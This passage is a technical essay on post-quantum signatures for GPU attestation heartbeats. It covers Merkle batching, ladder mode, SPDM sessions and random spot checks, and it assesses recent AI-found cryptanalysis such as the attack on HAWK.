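The chip can also keep using the hash-based key for its heartbeats but sign them in batches. Each minute it sends an unsigned report and stores the report's hash. At the end of the hour it combines the 60 hashes into a Merkle tree, as if they were one-time public keys, and signs the root.

With SLH-DSA-128s, the signature is about 131 bytes per heartbeat. A verifier that received all 60 reports needs only the signature, because it can rebuild the tree and compare the root. A verifier that has only one report needs the full signature and the report's authentication path, which is up to six hashes, or 192 bytes with SHA-256. For the fleet of 100,000 chips in the previous section, hourly batches reduce the five-year archive of signatures from 2.1 PB to 34 TB.

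The path should use 32-byte hashes, even though 128s itself uses 16-byte ones. With 16-byte hashes, someone who can influence a report's contents could find two reports with the same hash in about 2⁶⁴ attempts and later swap one for the other.

Signing once an hour delays verification by up to an hour. Until the signature arrives, the verifier can't trust a report, because anyone on the network could have written it. If the owner cuts the power after 50 minutes, the verifier has 50 reports that it can't check. It should count the whole hour as missing, because otherwise an owner could hide anything by cutting the power before the signature. Signing every five minutes would shorten this gap but take twelve times as many signatures, or 1,571 bytes per heartbeat.

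For attestations on request, the delay can be less than a second. While the chip spends 0.28 seconds on one 128s signature, it can collect the nonces from all new requests and build a tree over them, then sign the root. Every requester gets the same signature with a different path. A thousand simultaneous requests need only one signature, plus a path of ten hashes for each requester, so flooding the chip with requests is a much weaker attack.

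### A tree that keeps growing

With separate hourly trees, a record keeper can check an old heartbeat only with the signature from that hour. Merkle Tree Ladder mode, which Verisign engineers specified in an internet draft, solves this with a single tree that grows as messages arrive.

Sixty heartbeats don't fill a 64-leaf tree, so the chip divides them into the largest complete trees that fit, which have 32, 16, 8 and 4 leaves. The roots of these trees are the rungs of the ladder, and the chip signs the list of rungs. Each heartbeat then needs a path of at most five hashes, leading only to its own rung.

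After another hour there are 120 heartbeats, in trees of 64, 32, 16 and 8, and the chip signs the new rungs. The first 60 heartbeats are now all in the tree of 64, and their new paths pass through their old rungs on the way to the new one. A verifier that has only the first signed ladder can therefore check any of these paths by stopping at the old rung. A verifier with the second ladder can check all 120 heartbeats.

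After five years at one heartbeat a minute, the latest signed ladder covers all 2.63 million heartbeats with at most 22 rungs. The mode mixes a random value and the position into each leaf, so it can safely use 16-byte hashes with 128s. The longest path has 21 hashes, which take 336 bytes. A chip can send a path alone, called a condensed signature, to any verifier that already has a suitable ladder.

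The chip has to store the current rungs, which take up to 352 bytes, or start a new tree after each restart. If the owner rolled the rungs back, the chip might sign two conflicting histories, but with SLH-DSA this wouldn't help anyone forge its signatures. A careful verifier still keeps some old ladders, because an attacker who later took over the chip could sign a ladder with a different history.

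### One signature per session

An SPDM session needs only one signature, when it opens. The verifier sends a fresh ML-KEM public key, and the chip uses it to send back a secret that only the verifier can recover. The chip signs a record of the exchange, which proves its identity to the verifier. Both sides then derive the same session keys. Each later report carries an authentication code, typically 16 bytes, that only a party with those keys can compute.

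At one report a minute, a daily session spreads one 128s signature over 1,440 reports, or 5.5 bytes per report. The code brings the total to about 21 bytes, and the verifier can check each report immediately. But every verifier needs its own session, so three verifiers would triple the number of signatures.

A third party can't use these codes to confirm that a report came from the chip, because the verifier has the same keys and could have written the report itself. This doesn't matter to a cloud customer deciding whether to send data to a GPU, since the customer has no reason to fool itself. But a regulator that receives a cloud company's records months later can't rely on the codes, because the company could have invented the records.

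The session must also run all the way from the chip to the remote verifier, and the server's driver should only pass along their encrypted messages. If the session ends at the driver or the server's management controller instead, the owner has the keys and can send the verifier whatever reports it likes.

Sessions and batches work well together. The chip can send each report with a message authentication code, which the verifier can check immediately, and sign a Merkle root over the same reports every hour, so that third parties can check the signature later. The hour's delay is then much less of a problem.

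### Checking at random times

Some checks don't have to happen every minute. If a verifier requests attestations at random times, at an average rate r, the chance that it catches a violation lasting a time d is

p = 1 − e^(−rd)

| Average rate | Signatures in five years | 1-hour violation | 8 hours | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 261 | 0.6% | 5% | 13% | 63% |
| Once a day | 1,826 | 4% | 28% | 63% | 99.9% |
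| Four times a day | 7,305 | 15% | 74% | 98% | >99.99% |
| Once an hour | 43,830 | 63% | 99.97% | >99.99% | >99.99% |

A fixed daily check would always catch a violation that lasts a full day, while random checks averaging one a day would miss 37% of such violations. However, an owner who knows the schedule can evade a fixed check by pausing the violation briefly at that time each day. Choosing one random time within each day only partly solves this, because an owner whose chip was checked at one in the morning knows that no other check will come before midnight. The verifier should decide independently each minute whether to send a request, for example with a probability of 1 in 1,440. The owner then can't use the time since the last check to predict the next one.

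Random checks work best against violations that last a long time or involve many chips. If a smuggler removes 100 GPUs for a day and the verifier checks each one about once a month, at independent times, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching at least one missing GPU. At that rate, each chip would need only about 60 signatures in five years.

The formula assumes that a violation leaves no trace once it ends. This is true of a chip's location, but a chip that counts its own work can report the running total at the next check. For usage metering, less frequent checks therefore delay detection but don't make it less likely.

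### What remains if ML-DSA fails

Delegation saves the most hash-based signatures, but it makes every heartbeat depend on ML-DSA. Someone who could break ML-DSA could forge reports immediately. Renewing the key more often wouldn't help, since every new key would be equally weak.

The hash-based identity key would still be safe, so the verifier could tell the real chip from an impostor. The chip could use the identity key to certify a key for another signature scheme, without anyone visiting the data centre. If the identity key were also ML-DSA, a request for a new certificate could come from a forger, so somebody would have to inspect each chip in person.

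This recovery depends on several other signatures. If the manufacturer certified the identity key with ML-DSA, a forger could certify identities for chips that don't exist. If the chip checks firmware with only an ML-DSA signature, an attacker could install firmware that misuses the identity key. The replacement scheme would probably also arrive as a firmware update. A hash-based identity key therefore helps only if the certificates above it and the firmware checks also withstand a break of ML-DSA.

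The chip could also sign heartbeats directly with the identity key until a replacement was ready. SLH-DSA is better for this than a small LMS tree, because a chip with a hash circuit could use 128s to sign one heartbeat a minute indefinitely, while a ten-level LMS tree would run out of signatures after about six weeks of hourly heartbeats.

A secret break of ML-DSA is harder to handle, because the verifier wouldn't know to switch. Batching helps by having the chip sign each heartbeat with ML-DSA and, once an hour, sign a Merkle root over all of them with SLH-DSA. A forged heartbeat wouldn't be in the tree, so it could fool the verifier for at most an hour, and the hourly signatures would keep old records convincing. Batching adds 131 bytes per heartbeat, or 3% of an ML-DSA-87 signature.

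### The attack on HAWK

How much this insurance is worth depends on how likely ML-DSA is to fail. In July 2026, HAWK, another lattice scheme, turned out to be weaker than its designers thought. It was a candidate in NIST's search for additional signature schemes and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

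For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removes much of the reason to choose HAWK.

HAWK's security depends on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the same lattice has infinitely many descriptions. HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a known lattice, and its private key undoes the disguise. Mythos found a symmetry of that lattice, a way of mapping it onto itself, that no earlier attack had used.

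ML-DSA's public key is built from a random matrix A and t = As₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret lists of small numbers, rather than by disguising a known lattice. If s₂ were not added, an attacker could solve for s₁ with ordinary algebra. Recovering both secrets is the Module Learning With Errors problem, and HAWK's symmetry doesn't help with that. Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), adds that it doesn't transfer even to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

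The attack is still a reason for some caution about lattices. Mythos used known techniques that human experts could have combined, and HAWK's designers were experts. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), they included Leo Ducas, who also helped design the scheme that became ML-DSA. Researchers have studied ML-DSA's problem for longer than HAWK's, but two years of review evidently provide less assurance than they once seemed to.

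### A quantum attack on ML-DSA's own problem

Anthropic's next results came much closer to ML-DSA. In November 2026 it shared a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which both ML-DSA and ML-KEM use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as roughly n^(log n) when the number of components in the lattice is fixed and n, the size of each component, grows. This running time grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected.

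The algorithm is impractical for attacking ML-DSA at the sizes in use. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components, which greatly increases the number of operations the algorithm needs. CIRG estimates that attacking even ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less work, and even those are impractical. The security company Trail of Bits advises current users of ML-DSA to do nothing for now (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

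But CIRG expects somebody to improve the algorithm soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter at the sizes used in practice. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. However, Anthropic told the group that it had found no better non-quantum attack of its own on mainstream lattice schemes, which is mildly reassuring given its models' results against HAWK.

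Some alarms about lattices are false. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three researchers had proved by 15 August that no repair to the analysis could make the algorithm work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They attributed the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics, so better software wouldn't remove them. They also said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November lattice papers.

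They didn't name the affected schemes or explain the attacks. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. If Prince is right, someone might eventually forge today's GPU attestations without a quantum computer. That would make replacing elliptic curves more urgent, but it would be no reason to prefer SLH-DSA to ML-DSA.

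Outsiders can't check the assurance about NIST's standards while the findings stay secret. However, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in those standards. The NSA, which knows about the undisclosed findings, is urging operators to move to post-quantum schemes faster. That advice would be strange if it thought the findings threatened ML-DSA, the signature scheme its own rules favour.

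### Is a hash-based identity key worth having?

One reason to use a hash-based signature is that cryptographers have more confidence in hash functions. Reddy notes that they consider ML-DSA secure but trust hash-based signatures more. Green explains that designers of symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions, can make it as messy as they like, while public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure that may contain a shortcut for attackers. Too few people have studied those structures to rule that out.

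The AI results so far fit this pattern. Anthropic reported only less-than-tenfold improvements to attacks on two hash functions, Poseidon and the obsolete SHA-1, and listed none for SHA-256. Its attack on the AES cipher covers seven of ten rounds and is far from practical. This evidence is limited because nobody outside the company knows how thoroughly its models searched for attacks on SHA-256.

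A chip is also harder to change than a server. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to switch algorithms now matters more than confidence in any one of them. If ML-DSA is broken, a GPU with an ML-DSA identity key fixed in silicon can't switch safely to another algorithm. Adding a hash-based key gives it a way to switch, and that key may need to produce as few as 60 signatures in five years.

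The case for using ML-DSA alone is that a second scheme requires the chipmaker to write, test and protect more code now, for a benefit that may never come. A mistake in that code is probably more likely than a break of ML-DSA in the next five years. The second scheme also doesn't protect against such a break if any other part of the chain depends on ML-DSA, which is likely in a server with components from many vendors. The NSA's rules exclude hash-based identity keys in national security systems.

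CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level that an application can support and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. ML-DSA-87 meets the first recommendation with little overhead. Pairing it with an elliptic-curve signature looks like a poor way to meet the second after December, because the same attacker might soon be able to break both. SLH-DSA is a better choice, and batching or delegation makes it practical by reducing the number of SLH-DSA signatures needed.

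The decision should depend mostly on who would have to recover from a break of ML-DSA. An operator that owns its GPUs and trusts its own staff could connect to each chip locally and certify new keys, so ML-DSA alone is probably enough. A regulator that distrusts the owner would have to send inspectors to every data centre, and until they had finished, any heartbeat might be forged. For that regulator, a hash-based identity key and an hourly SLH-DSA signature are worth the small overhead.
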